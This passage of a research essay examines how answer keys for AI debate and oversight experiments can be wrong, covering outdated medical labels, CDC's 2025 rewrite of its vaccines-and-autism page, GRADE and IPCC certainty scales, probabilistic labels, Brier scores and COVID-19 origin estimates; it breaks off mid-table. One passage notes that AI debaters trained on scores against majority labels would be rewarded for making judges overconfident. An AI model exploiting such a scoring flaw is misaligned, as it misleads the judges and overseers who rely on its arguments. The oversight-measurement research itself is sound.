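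In both studies, models did worse on more recent medical knowledge, and the decline began well before the end of their training data. A model's official cutoff date is therefore a poor guide to whether its answers reflect a particular revision.

### When debaters, judges and the key use the same literature

An old answer key makes it more likely that the AI debaters and judge share the key's errors, which can inflate a measured gain. The models may draw more on the research behind the key than on the research that later overturned it.

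Newer models may know more of the later research, so switching to them could lower the score on an answer key that predates it. An experimenter comparing protocols should therefore use the same models throughout and report the date of the evidence behind each label.

Telling models to answer as of the answer key's date would not reliably solve the problem, given GPT-5's results on historical guidance. The same weakness affects back-tests, in which participants are supposed to use only what was known at the time. Updating the key removes errors that newer research has exposed, but not errors that the latest reviews and the models share.

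Giving the judge the relevant document should help more. In Epstein's test, models' accuracy without sources ranged from 51.5% to 92.7%, and 86% of the failures disappeared when Epstein supplied the rule. Zeng and colleagues' models did less well when given evidence, but they had the harder task of reconciling an old recommendation with new evidence and writing out the result. Epstein's models received only the current rule and filled in short answers. A debate in which one side quotes the old guideline and the other quotes the new one is closer to Zeng and colleagues' task.

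Documents are less likely to help when they leave the question open. Epstein included five immunisation questions on which the guideline gives no instruction, and the models gave one anyway in 82% of their answers. Two debaters assigned opposite answers would have the same fault by design, because neither could argue that the guideline leaves the decision to the doctor.

Experimenters could measure how a protocol responds to outdated labels by running debates on the 115 MedChangeQA questions that switched between supported and refuted. They would score the same verdicts against both the older and the latest labels. If debate moved judges toward the older labels, it would be reinforcing outdated knowledge, and experimenters could use the size of the shift to correct results from other ageing answer keys.

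## Whose consensus counts as the answer

An experimenter who wants a consensus label has to decide whose consensus to use. That choice can determine the answer. For example, an international advisory group supported vitamin A supplements while WHO considered the evidence insufficient. The table compares five kinds of source.

| Source | How it reaches a verdict | How it expresses certainty |
|---|---|---|
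| Health agency, such as CDC or WHO | Staff and advisory committees assess the evidence, and the agency's leaders decide what to publish | Often a flat statement, sometimes a formal grade |
| Assessment panel, such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Hundreds of scientists assess the literature, and outside experts and governments comment on drafts | Defined terms for confidence and probability |
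| Systematic review, such as Cochrane's | A small team searches for every study that meets stated criteria and combines the results | A grade for each outcome |
| Professional society, such as the American Academy of Pediatrics | A committee of members drafts a statement and the leadership approves it | Varies, often a flat statement |
| Survey of scientists | Individual scientists answer the same question separately | The percentage who agree |

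An agency's leaders can publish a position that its scientists do not hold. They can also replace its advisers, as US health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. did in June 2025 when he dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises CDC on vaccines. Governments approve the IPCC's main summaries line by line, so diplomats influence the wording, although the scientists can refuse changes that conflict with the full report. A few people write each Cochrane review, and the mask review's lead author and Cochrane's editor-in-chief publicly disagreed about what it had found. Members of a professional society may have a financial interest in the treatments it recommends.

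Only a survey measures agreement directly, and its result depends on who is asked. Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman reported in 2009 that 82% of 3,146 earth scientists thought human activity was a significant factor in changing global temperatures. Of the 77 climate specialists who were actively publishing on the subject, 75 (97%) agreed.

### What "moderate certainty" and "very likely" mean

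Cochrane, WHO and many guideline writers use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) to rate the certainty of the evidence on each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials start at high, and observational studies usually start at low. Reviewers lower the rating if the studies are prone to bias, contradict one another, only indirectly address the question or give imprecise results, or if unfavourable results have probably gone unpublished. They can raise it if the effect is very large, if higher doses have stronger effects, or if the likely biases would have hidden the effect instead of creating it.

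A high rating means the reviewers are very confident that the true effect is close to their estimate, while a very low one means the true effect is probably quite different from it. The rating describes confidence in an estimate, so an annotator cannot translate it directly into "true" or "false".

Evidence with the same certainty rating can differ widely in precision, as two Cochrane reviews show. Jefferson and colleagues rated the evidence that community masking makes little or no difference as moderate certainty. In a 2021 review, Carlo Di Pietrantonj and colleagues gave the same rating to the evidence that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine is not associated with autism. The MMR result, from about 1.2 million children, was compatible with a range from 15% fewer autism diagnoses to 1% more, while the mask result was compatible with a range from 28% fewer infections to 42% more.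 An annotator who relied on the ratings would enter both conclusions in the answer key as equally sound if moderate certainty were enough, and leave out both if high certainty were required.

The IPCC's confidence scale runs from very low to very high and combines the quality and amount of evidence with the degree of agreement, which GRADE does not rate. Its separate likelihood scale defines terms by probability. "Likely" means at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, "extremely likely" at least 95% and "virtually certain" at least 99%.

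Likelihood terms are especially useful to an experimenter because they limit the label error rate, e. If the IPCC's probabilities are accurate and an annotator marks every "likely" finding as true, up to 34% of the labels may be wrong. The limit is 10% for "very likely" findings and 1% for "virtually certain" ones. For a gain of 6.9 points, as in the COVID-19 debates, the break-even shifts at those three limits would be about 10, 34.5 and 345 points. A shift cannot exceed 100 points, so wrong labels could not account for the whole gain if every claim were virtually certain.

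### A rule that trusted .gov addresses

Looking up the right panel for every claim takes time, so dataset builders may give annotators a general rule about sources instead. For *CoVERT*, Mohr, Wührl and Klinger (2022) collected 300 tweets that made medical claims about COVID-19 and recruited 78 students, most with a biomedical degree, to check them. The students searched Google for a credible source that confirmed or refuted each claim. The instructions gave .gov and .mil websites as examples of credible sources, along with news, medical and scientific articles. If students found nothing after two minutes of searching, they marked the claim as unverifiable.

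Three students checked each tweet, and the majority verdict became the label. Of the claims, 198 were labeled supported, 66 refuted and 36 not enough information. Agreement between pairs of students was moderate, at 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. In five cases, two students cited the same web page but disagreed about whether it supported the claim. One such claim was that COVID-19 can cause hearing impairment, tinnitus and dizziness.

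The students cited the CDC among their most frequent sources, which Mohr and colleagues took as a sign of careful work. That was reasonable in 2021, because the rule steered students away from rumours and few of them could have assessed the research in two minutes. Mohr and colleagues also warned that their verdicts might go out of date as researchers learned more, but they did not consider that a trusted website might change while the research stayed the same.

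### CDC's page on vaccines and autism

In August 2025, CDC's *Autism and Vaccines* stated that studies had shown "no link" between receiving vaccines and developing autism, and that researchers had found no link with any vaccine ingredient.

On 19 November CDC replaced the page and called its earlier statement "not an evidence-based claim", on the grounds that research had not excluded a link between infant vaccines and autism. It also wrote that health authorities had ignored studies supporting a link. CDC kept the old heading, "Vaccines do not cause autism", but added an asterisk and explained in a footnote that the heading remained because of an agreement with Bill Cassidy, the chair of the Senate health committee.

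Kennedy told The New York Times that he had personally ordered the change. No new finding prompted it. KFF Health News reported that no one consulted CDC's own developmental disability group. A spokesman for Kennedy's department defended the new page as "gold standard science" in a reply to FactCheck.org, which examined the page's arguments in *Revised CDC Website About Autism and Vaccines Is Not Evidence-Based*.

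One of those arguments has some substance, because the older statement that studies had shown no link with "vaccines" was broader than the official reviews, which graded the evidence separately for each vaccine. As CDC acknowledges on the new page, reviewers have found strong evidence that MMR is not associated with autism. For DTaP, the infant vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, the Institute of Medicine concluded in 2012 that the evidence was inadequate to accept or reject a causal link, and a federal review in 2021 found no new studies.

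But researchers have tested the proposed ways infant vaccines might cause autism, including a mercury-based preservative, aluminium and the total number of antigens (the substances that provoke an immune response). FactCheck.org cites a 2025 study of more than 1.2 million Danish children that found no association between autism and the aluminium in vaccines such as DTaP. On its new page, CDC dismisses the MMR studies partly because they are observational. The only alternative, a randomised trial that withheld measles vaccine from children, would be unethical, so no feasible study could meet CDC's standard. CDC treated a lack of absolute proof as an open question, the opposite of WHO's mistake in March 2020, when it treated a lack of evidence for airborne spread as proof against it.

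Medical and scientific organisations replied within a day. In the American College of Physicians' *Statement from Leading Medical, Health and Patient Advocacy Groups* (2025), 46 organisations, including the American Medical Association, the Infectious Diseases Society of America and the Autistic Self Advocacy Network, called the idea that vaccines cause autism "outdated, disproven". The American Academy of Pediatrics counted more than 40 high-quality studies since 1998, covering over 5.6 million people in seven countries. UN News' *WHO expert group reaffirms no link between vaccines and autism* (2025) reports that a WHO committee met on 27 November to examine 31 studies published since 2010 and again found no causal link.

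CDC edited the page again in July 2026, while Cassidy was deciding whether to support the nominee for CDC director. Disability Scoop's *CDC Faces Renewed Criticism Over Stance On Autism, Vaccines* (2026) reports that only the footnote changed, and that it now states that scientists have not identified the root causes of autism. The head of a coalition of more than 300 autism researchers called that statement "simply false" because much is known about the genetic causes. NOTUS's *The CDC’s Website Still Cites a Retracted Study Linking Vaccines and Autism* reports that CDC also left in a 2010 study on the hepatitis B vaccine that the publisher had retracted in May. In August, CBS News' *RFK Jr.'s quiet hunt for autism culprits stalls* reported that Kennedy's research effort had not yet produced evidence of a link.

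An annotator who took labels from this page would have produced a different answer key before and after the change.

| Claim | Page in August 2025 | Page since November 2025 | Research evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines cause autism | False | Not enough information | False |
| The MMR vaccine causes autism | False | False or not enough information, depending on the sentence chosen | False |
| The DTaP vaccine causes autism | False | Not enough information | Very probably false, although official reviews call the direct evidence insufficient |
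| "Vaccines do not cause autism" is an evidence-based claim | True | False | True |

An annotator who read only the heading would still mark the first claim as false. *CoVERT*'s students could also have turned to news or medical articles, and three of them might have outweighed the page. A strict .gov rule would not give a consistent answer, because PubMed, the government's index of medical research, also has a .gov address and lists the Danish studies that CDC disputes, along with thousands of weak papers on other subjects.

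In a debate experiment, a bad label of this kind would probably mislead the judges as well. If debaters give the web addresses of their sources, as in the COVID-19 experiment, a debater defending the new CDC position could link to a government page, and judges who had learned to trust such pages might be persuaded.

Some American doctors have already had to choose an authority on vaccines other than CDC. *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump's CDC on Vaccine Guidance* (Brown, 2026) reports that many pediatricians say they can no longer direct families to CDC as a trusted source, and that some are writing their own material.

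### When agreement is evidence of truth

Replacing CDC with the 46 organisations would give the right label in this case, but experimenters need a reason to trust one group's agreement over another's. The philosopher Boaz Miller proposed one in 2013. Scientists may agree because they know the answer, or because of chance, a shared prejudice or a common interest. Miller argues that knowledge is the best explanation for their agreement when three conditions hold. First, the scientists must use their terms in the same way and share standards of evidence, so that they are agreeing about the same thing. Second, different lines of evidence must appear to support the conclusion. Third, the people who agree must be socially diverse, which makes it less likely that they all have the same bias.

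The consensus on vaccines and autism meets these conditions well. It draws on studies of different vaccines and ingredients in several countries, and doctors, epidemiologists and autistic people's own organisations all accept it. However, the 46 signatures do not represent 46 separate reviews of the evidence. *Linking Vaccines to Autism is Unproven and Dangerous* (2025), published by one of the signers, the American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP), quoted CDC's earlier wording in September, and the AAFP had to add a further note dated 19 November. An annotator who counted the AAFP and CDC as separate sources would have counted the same CDC page twice. The WHO committee's verdict counts for more because its members examined the studies themselves.

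Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science, argues in *Why Trust Science?* (2019) that scientists earn trust collectively, by exposing claims to prolonged criticism from people with different backgrounds and assumptions. No single method guarantees the truth, and individual scientists are often wrong. On this view, an agency's page deserves trust because of the expert scrutiny behind it. When officials bypass that scrutiny, readers have no more reason to believe the page than any other statement by a politician.

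Peter Vickers, a philosopher at Durham University, argues in *Identifying Future-Proof Science* (2022) that a claim is safe from later revision if at least 95% of the relevant scientists would state it as a fact, without hedging, and if their community is large, international and diverse.

To find out whether anyone could measure this, Vickers and a team of philosophers and social scientists ran a survey in June 2023. Colleagues at 30 institutions in 12 countries emailed 20,085 scientists at their own institutions to ask how strongly they agreed that science had put it "beyond reasonable doubt" that a virus causes COVID-19. Answering on the five-point scale took about ten seconds, and 6,807 scientists (34%) replied.

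That response rate is good for an unsolicited survey, but if 95% of those who reply agree with a statement, the share among everyone invited could in principle be anywhere from 32% to 98%. The survey also covered scientists in general, while Vickers's criterion refers to relevant scientists. And testing a whole answer key takes many more replies than testing one statement. Dividing the 6,807 replies among the 121 claims in the COVID-19 debate experiment would give each claim about 56. With so few, a result of 95% would have a margin of error of almost six points, even if non-responders held the same views as those who replied.

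Whether such criteria would have prevented past errors depends partly on who was surveyed. Most American geologists rejected continental drift from the 1920s until the 1960s, when new evidence from the ocean floor persuaded them that continents move. Surveying them in 1930 would probably have produced a false label. But Oreskes and Vickers both emphasise that the theory had more support elsewhere, for example from the British geologist Arthur Holmes. An international survey would have found disagreement, and the question would have been left out of the answer key.

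In 2000 the American Academy of Pediatrics advised keeping peanuts from infants at high risk of allergy until the age of three. George Du Toit and colleagues tested the advice in a trial of 640 high-risk infants, published in 2015. By the age of five, 17.2% of those who avoided peanuts were allergic to them, compared with 3.2% of those who ate them regularly. No trial had supported the original advice, so a GRADE rating would have given annotators reason not to rely on it. The academy is right about autism because of the studies behind its position, and its name alone would have been a poor guide to which advice to trust.

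Hormone therapy is a harder test for Miller's conditions. In the 1990s many American doctors believed that taking hormones after menopause protected women against heart disease. Several kinds of evidence seemed to agree. Women who took hormones had fewer heart attacks, their cholesterol improved, and heart disease was rare before menopause. In 2002 the Women's Health Initiative, a trial of 16,608 women, reported 29% more coronary heart disease among those assigned to a common combination of hormones. The earlier observational studies shared a weakness, because women who chose hormones tended to be healthier and wealthier to begin with. An annotator applying Miller's conditions in 1995 could easily have concluded that the evidence was varied enough.

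Vickers could reply that fewer than 95% of specialists would have called the benefit a fact, since some thought a large trial was necessary. That is probably right, but nobody surveyed them, and after a consensus has collapsed it is easy to decide that it was never strong enough to count. Researchers can properly test the 95% threshold only by recording agreement now and checking decades later which claims survived.

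### Consensus, evidence or settled questions only

The best argument for consensus labels is that the alternative is usually the experimenter's own judgement. A graduate student reading one abstract is more likely to make a mistake than a panel that has read hundreds of papers. Experimenters also want their protocol to succeed, and a rule fixed in advance stops them from choosing labels that make it look good. A different team can apply the same rule and get the same labels. On this view, the CDC case doesn't count against consensus labels, because the new page never reflected a consensus. A rule that required agreement between, for example, WHO, the main professional societies and the latest systematic reviews would have excluded it.

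People who favour labelling by evidence, even when it contradicts official bodies, can point out that official positions change slowly. WHO did not describe COVID-19 as airborne until December 2021, so an answer key based on its position would have marked the scientists who argued for airborne spread in July 2020 wrong for over a year. Oversight should help people notice when official positions lag behind the evidence. Under such a key, a judge who noticed this would score worse, and developers who trained models on the scores would teach them to repeat official positions.

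Everyone claims to follow the evidence, including Kennedy's department. Experimenters therefore need a procedure that others can check, so that "evidence" doesn't just mean the experimenter's opinion. They could name the body of research in advance, have several specialists grade it without knowing which answer the protocol favours, and publish the reasons for each label. This takes much more work than looking up an agency's position. The labels would also be evidence-relative, so they could still be wrong about the facts.

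Restricting the test to settled questions avoids both problems. If only 1% of labels are wrong, they can shift a gain of 6.9 points by at most two points. The questions can still be controversial with the public. Many parents doubt the scientific consensus that vaccines do not cause autism, so experimenters can use that question to study whether debate corrects firmly held false beliefs. Rahman and colleagues attempted something similar with COVID-19 sceptics.

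Settled questions are the safest choice for measuring the percentage of correct answers. But they cannot show how a protocol performs when specialists disagree, and a protocol that simply teaches judges to trust mainstream sources would do well on them. Experimenters who want to include live disputes could score the verdicts against two answer keys, one from a consensus rule and one from graded evidence, and report both results. If debate makes judges more accurate by one key but less accurate by the other, readers need to see the claims on which the keys differ.

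### What AI developers tell their models

AI developers face the same choice when they decide how models should answer the public. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks them to base their confidence on evidence and sound reasoning, even where this conflicts with official scientific or government bodies. It asks them to be reticent where informed people disagree because of differing values or ambiguous evidence, and to speak plainly where the evidence is clear. OpenAI's Model Spec tells models to describe significant views fairly, particularly those that reliable sources support. A model following that instruction still has to decide whether the CDC's page is a reliable source.

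These rules affect oversight experiments because the judges are often AI models. A judge trained to put evidence above official statements would reject the CDC's new position and be marked wrong if the answer key came from the agency's website. An experimenter could then mistake the mismatch between the judge's and the key's standards of truth for a lack of ability.

If models weigh the evidence for themselves, their developers gain much of the authority that agencies lose. *Truthful AI* (Evans et al., 2021) anticipated this problem and proposes standards for what AI systems may assert, along with institutions to enforce them. It suggests that systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have detected this. Under that standard, repeating WHO's March 2020 position on airborne spread might have been acceptable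 at the time but would not have been in 2023.

Evans and colleagues warn that political interests could capture the bodies that judge truthfulness and use them for censorship and propaganda. The change to CDC's page shows how easily this can happen, since Kennedy did not need to persuade the agency's scientists or alter any study. Any dataset that drew its labels automatically from the page would have included the new position at its next update. Experimenters can detect such changes by storing the exact wording and date of each label's source, and they can have someone review the evidence whenever the wording changes.

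## Probabilistic labels for questions on which experts disagree

When experts disagree, an experimenter can drop the question or use the majority's answer. Medical datasets, in which several doctors often label the same image, usually use the majority's answer. Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025) object in *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* that an image then gets the same label whether six of ten experts call it positive or all ten do. A probabilistic label preserves this difference by giving a probability, such as 60%, instead of "true" or "false".

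### How disagreement affects scores

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, compare matching a majority label to tossing a biased coin. If a share s of experts backs the majority label, and another expert with the same training is as likely to choose it as the panel members were, that expert's expected accuracy is s. On 100 questions that each split the experts 60 to 40, such an expert would have about one chance in 60,000 of scoring 80% or more. If 90% of experts backed each majority label, the chance would be 99%.

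They checked this prediction on 500 chest X-rays. Five radiologists had independently marked each X-ray for nine findings, such as an enlarged heart, and the majority's answer became the label. Three other radiologists matched the label about 95% of the time when the five had been unanimous, and 63% of the time when the five had split three to two, close to the predicted 60%.

Elangovan and colleagues also tested AI models on the X-rays. The table shows accuracy for one finding, the presence of tubes, pacemakers and similar devices.

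| Votes for the label | X-rays | Other radiologists | Gemini 3 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five of five | 345 | 98% | 72% | 72% |
| Four of five | 105 | 90% | 77% | 76% |
| Three of five | 50 | 67% | 62% | 60% |
| All X-rays | 500 | 93% | 72% | 72% |

The radiologists beat Gemini 3 by 26 points on the unanimous X-rays but by only 5 points, or two or three images, on the most divided ones. On F1, a measure that balances missed findings against false alarms, the average gap between radiologists and models across all findings was close to zero at three votes in five. Gemini 2.5 appeared to beat its successor, Gemini 3, on the divided X-rays, although Gemini 3 was better on the unanimous ones.

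This kind of accuracy can exceed the share s. A model that had learned to predict how most radiologists vote could match every label decided by a three-to-two vote without being better at radiology than the people who voted.

A model can also appear to match experts because the test is so hard to pass that it hides the experts' advantage. Dolphin and Knowles (2026), in *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images*, compared models with dermatologists on 78 cases that were harder than average. A dermatologist's first diagnosis matched the leading diagnosis of two colleagues only 28.6% of the time, and the best model's matched it 29.1% of the time. But when any overlap with either colleague's list of possible diagnoses counted as a match, the dermatologists scored 74.4% and the model 68.4%.

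Elangovan and colleagues recommend grouping questions by how much the experts agree and reporting the score for each group, along with the number of questions and experts. In a debate experiment, five specialists could vote on every claim, and the experimenters would report separate gains for claims whose label received five, four and three votes. The gain on unanimous claims would be the most informative. If 40% of three-to-two labels are wrong (e = 0.4) and the errors are unrelated to the judges' verdicts, the measured gain is the true gain multiplied by 1 − 2e, or 0.2, so a true gain of 10 points would appear as 2.

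Probabilistic labels require several votes per claim, but *Check-COVID*, the source of the COVID-19 claims, has only one annotator's label for each. A single vote does not amount to 100% agreement. Elangovan and colleagues add that a senior expert who breaks a tie only adds one more vote, since a different senior expert might have decided the other way.

### The Brier score

Experimenters who sort claims by agreement still score each verdict as right or wrong. If judges give probabilities instead, experimenters can use the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, so lower scores are better.

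Suppose that a judge reports a probability p that a claim is true, and that the probability of its being true is q. With probability q the judge loses (1 − p)², and with probability 1 − q the judge loses p². The expected loss is therefore

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term (p − q)² is zero only when the judge reports q, so judges do best by reporting the probability they believe. The term q(1 − q) is the loss that remains even when the judge reports q. It is largest, at 0.25, when q is 0.5. Because it does not depend on the judge, it cancels when experimenters compare two protocols on the same claims.

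Suppose q is 0.6, a majority vote has labeled the claim "true", and a debate raises the judge's confidence that it is true from 60% to 90%.

| Judge's probability | Loss against the label "true" | Expected loss against q = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, before debate | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 90%, after debate | 0.01 | 0.33 |

The debate removed nearly all of the judge's error when scored against "true", but the probabilistic label shows that it made a well-calibrated judge overconfident. Among 100 such claims, about 40 would be false, and the judge would lose 0.81 on each of those. Measured accuracy would not change, because it ignores confidence. A developer who trained AI debaters on the score against "true" would reward them for making judges overconfident.

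Elangovan and colleagues doubt that labels recording the experts' split solve the problem, since on an evenly divided question even an expert does no better than a coin toss. That is true of yes-or-no answers, but different stated probabilities still receive different expected scores. When q is 0.5, a judge who says 50% has an expected loss of 0.25, and one who says 90% has 0.41. Scores on such a question cannot distinguish an expert who knows the evidence is balanced from a novice who says 50% about everything, so the experimenter also has to include questions on which the evidence is clearer.

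Lionetti and colleagues found that using probabilities as labels can change which system appears best. They ranked four image-recognition networks on nine medical tasks, using majority labels and then the experts' averaged ratings, and a different network came first on several tasks. They measured how well each network ranks images, not its Brier score, but the cause is similar, because borderline images no longer count as clear successes or failures. When they randomly resampled the annotations, the network rankings based on probabilities were also more stable.

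### Confidence in the COVID-19 debates

Rahman and colleagues report Brier scores of 0.231 for judges after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Someone who gave every claim a 50% chance without reading it would score 0.25. By this measure, judges did slightly better than that baseline after debate and considerably worse after consultancy.

Much of the loss came from misplaced confidence. If judges are right a fraction A of the time and always report a confidence of A, their Brier score will be A(1 − A). That would be 0.21 for the debate judges, who were right 70.1% of the time, and 0.24 for the consultancy judges, who were right 60.0%. The difference in accuracy therefore accounts for only about 0.03 of the 0.104 gap between the protocols, and the rest reflects how judges used the confidence scale. Both groups were overconfident, especially at confidence ratings above 80.

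Some judges may not have treated the scale as a probability. Someone who marks a claim true with a confidence of 20 probably means "I'm mostly guessing", not "this is 80% likely to be false". Rahman and colleagues seem to have scored the ratings as probabilities, which would heavily penalise a correct guess made with low confidence. Asking "How likely is it that this claim is true?" would avoid the problem.

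The scores also treat every label as certain, although each one rests on a single abstract. If each label had a 90% chance of being right, a judge's expected loss would rise by 0.1 × (2p − 1), where p is the probability the judge gave to the answer in the key. The increase would be largest for judges who confidently agreed with the key. If the debate judges gave that answer 10 points more probability on average than the consultancy judges did, in line with their lead in accuracy, debate's advantage would shrink from 0.104 to about 0.084. The conclusion that debate produced better-calibrated judges would still hold with this much doubt about the labels.

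### Why a share of votes is not a probability of truth

The simplest choice for q is the share of experts who vote "true", but this can be badly wrong. Suppose ten experts each think a claim is 60% likely to be true. If they have to vote "true" or "false", all ten will vote "true", so q will be 100% even though each expert's estimate is 60%.

The right value of q depends on why the ten experts each arrived at 60%. If they have all read the same small trial, their agreement adds no evidence beyond the trial, and q is still 60%. But suppose each has seen different evidence that would, on its own, move a person from 50% to 60%. Each piece of evidence then multiplies the odds by 1.5, so ten pieces raise them from 1 to 1 to about 58 to 1, and q is 98%.

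A divided vote is just as hard to convert into a probability. Suppose ten experts vote six to four that a claim is true, they make their errors independently, and the claim was equally likely to be true or false before they voted. If each expert is right 60% of the time, the claim is 69% likely to be true. If each is right 90% of the time, it is 99% likely, although such experts would split six to four only about once in 90 claims. An experimenter who used 60% as the label would be making a different assumption from either of these, probably without noticing.

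### Asking for probabilities

Experimenters can avoid some of this guesswork by asking the experts for probabilities. If ten experts each say 60%, the label would be 60% instead of the 100% that a yes-or-no vote would give. The experimenters still have to decide how to combine the answers. Averaging works well when the experts have all seen the same evidence, but it is too cautious when each has seen different evidence.

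Experts may also be overconfident, which would make the labels too extreme. Replacing the experts with AI models would not help much at present. Dolphin and Knowles asked their three models to rate their confidence in each diagnosis on the five-point scale that the dermatologists had used. The models were overconfident, and their ratings hardly varied with the difficulty of the case.

### Estimating how reliable each annotator is

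When only votes are available, statistical models can estimate how reliable each annotator is. A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published the classic method in 1979. It starts with provisional labels, such as the majority's, and calculates how often each annotator departs from them, separately for true and false claims. It then uses those error rates to recalculate the probability that each claim is true, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing. If one annotator marks almost everything "true", the method gives that person's "true" votes very little weight, while a rare "false" from the same person may get a lot.

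Models of this kind also estimate the label error rate, e, without an answer key. *CleanPatrick* (Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues, 2025) collected 496,377 votes from 933 medical crowd workers looking for faults in a set of skin images. The workers included experts and novices, and the researchers allowed for some deliberately not doing the task. Their model estimated that 1.3% of the final labels were wrong about whether two images were near duplicates, compared with 8.4% about whether an image had the wrong diagnosis. If the model's assumptions hold, an experimenter could put such an estimate straight into the formulas for measured gain.

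### Keeping several possible answers

Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, developed a method for questions with many possible answers and applied it to photographs of skin problems, which could show any of 419 conditions. Several dermatologists had ranked the likely diagnoses for each case. Earlier researchers had combined the rankings by giving first, second and third choices weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, then treated the condition with the highest total as the truth.

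Stutz and colleagues instead use the lists to estimate how probable each condition is. A handful of opinions cannot determine those probabilities exactly, so they use a statistical model to generate 1,000 sets of probabilities compatible with the lists. For each set, they check whether the AI system's suggestions include the most probable condition, and they report the average result and how much it varies.

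In one case, the leading candidates were hemangioma, a usually harmless growth of blood vessels, and melanoma, a dangerous cancer. Hemangioma ranked first in some sets of probabilities and melanoma in others. One AI system included hemangioma but not melanoma in its three suggestions, while another system included both. Both systems would have been marked correct if the only label were "hemangioma". With the new method, the first system scored 70% and the second scored 100%.

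The leading diagnosis was substantially uncertain in at least a quarter of the cases. A system's overall accuracy varied by up to four percentage points depending on which set of probabilities the researchers used. A similar spread in an oversight experiment would matter, because four points is more than half of the 6.9-point gain in the COVID-19 debates.

The method still requires a judgement about how reliable the dermatologists are. Stutz and colleagues think this is too hard to determine, so they repeat the analysis over a range of reliability values. The results also depend on the statistical model. With their alternative model, the system that missed melanoma scored 52% instead of 70%.

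They also distinguish uncertainty due to imperfect annotation from uncertainty due to missing information. More or better-trained dermatologists would reduce the first kind but not the second, because they still could not see what a photograph does not show.

### When experts make the same mistakes

The Dawid and Skene method and Stutz and colleagues' models both assume that annotators' errors are independent. In a true-or-false test, this means that, given whether a claim is actually true, one annotator's mistake does not make another's more likely. The assumption fails when annotators have read the same misleading paper, learned the same mistaken rule, discussed the question or copied the same authority.

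Suppose five annotators labeled claims about airborne spread in March 2020. Four followed WHO's statement that the virus was not airborne, and the fifth, an aerosol specialist, disagreed. The Dawid and Skene method would count the four matching answers as separate pieces of evidence. If there were many such claims, it would also estimate a high error rate for the specialist and give that person's votes less weight. The true claim that the virus was airborne would therefore receive a probabilistic label very close to "false".

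Experts who work separately can still make the same mistakes because the material misleads them in the same way. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) trained five types of neural network to diagnose skin images and found that all of them misclassified the same images more often than chance would explain. Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years of experience, then examined 190 of these difficult images and 80 that every network had classified correctly. Their agreement with the dataset's labels, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.61 on the easier images and 0.08 on the difficult ones.

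Agreement among the dermatologists fell less, from 0.456 to 0.275. On the difficult images, they still agreed somewhat with one another but hardly at all with the labels, so either they tended to make the same mistakes or some of the labels were wrong. Poor image quality was part of the explanation, since 18 of the 270 images were blurred or otherwise unclear enough to give the dermatologists trouble. Adding AI models to a panel of experts may therefore contribute less independent evidence than the number of votes suggests.

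If the errors of any two experts have a correlation of 0.5, averaging ten estimates is only about as precise as averaging 1.8 independent ones. Adding more experts cannot raise that figure above two.

### The origin of COVID-19

The pandemic's origin is a good test of probabilistic labels because the question is still open and two groups have published probabilities for it. The main possibilities are natural spillover, in which an infected animal passed the virus to a person, and a research-related accident.

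*The Origin and Implications of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2024) surveyed virologists, epidemiologists and other specialists. Of the 1,138 people invited, 168, in 47 countries, gave usable answers. Their average probability for a natural origin was 77% and the median was 90%. Four in five thought a natural origin more likely than not, so a majority vote would label it "true". That label would not show the wide spread of estimates, which included 42 of at least 96% and 23 below 50%. About half of the experts thought major gaps in knowledge remained.

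The response rate was 15%, so people with strong opinions may be overrepresented. The researchers also excluded countries that Freedom House rates as "not free", to avoid answers given under political pressure. This was sensible, but it left out scientists in China, where the outbreak began.

Good Judgment's *Superforecasting the Origins of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024) reports the views of 54 forecasters whom the company had selected for their accuracy on earlier questions. Together they gave 74% to a natural origin, 25% to a research accident and 1% to anything else. Over ten weeks of discussion and more than 750 comments, they settled into two camps, and ten of them considered an accident the most likely cause. Most roughly agreed on how often viruses spread naturally from animals to people. They disagreed more about whether Chinese officials were covering up an accident or behaving as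 an authoritarian government would in any crisis.

The agreement between the two estimates, 77% and 74%, is weaker confirmation than it looks, because both groups could draw on the same published studies and because John Halstead, who co-wrote the expert survey, also commissioned the forecasters' survey. In the days after the forecasters received a reading list from their client, their estimate for a natural origin fell from 73% to 67% before recovering.

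Official bodies disagree more sharply. In June 2025, an advisory group to WHO concluded that the available evidence pointed to natural spillover, but that China had not shared much of the information needed to assess every hypothesis. WHO's director-general said that all hypotheses, including a laboratory leak, must remain under consideration. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) presents a leak as the true origin. Michigan Public's *Animal spillover?* (2026) describes a July 2026 Senate hearing at which the two sides were still arguing.

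An experimenter using these probabilities has to match them to the wording of a claim. Good Judgment's 25% includes accidents with natural viruses, such as a researcher catching one while collecting samples from animals. The sceptical judges in the COVID-19 debate experiment believed the narrower claim that the virus was man-made. The label for that claim should be lower than 25%, even if the forecasters were exactly right.

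### Does the dispute just move to q?

People who cannot agree on whether a claim is true may be no more likely to agree on its probability. An experimenter who changes a claim's label from "true" to "77% likely to be true" has still chosen whose opinion to base the label on.

How much this matters depends on the judge's answers. With the Brier score, changing the judge's probability improves the expected score if q is closer to the new probability than to the old one. The table shows two ways a debate could change a judge's probability that COVID-19 had a natural origin. Negative numbers mean the expected loss fell, so the judge improved.

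| Source of q | q | Judge moves from 60% to 80% | Judge moves from 70% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment's forecasters | 0.74 | −0.016 | +0.024 |
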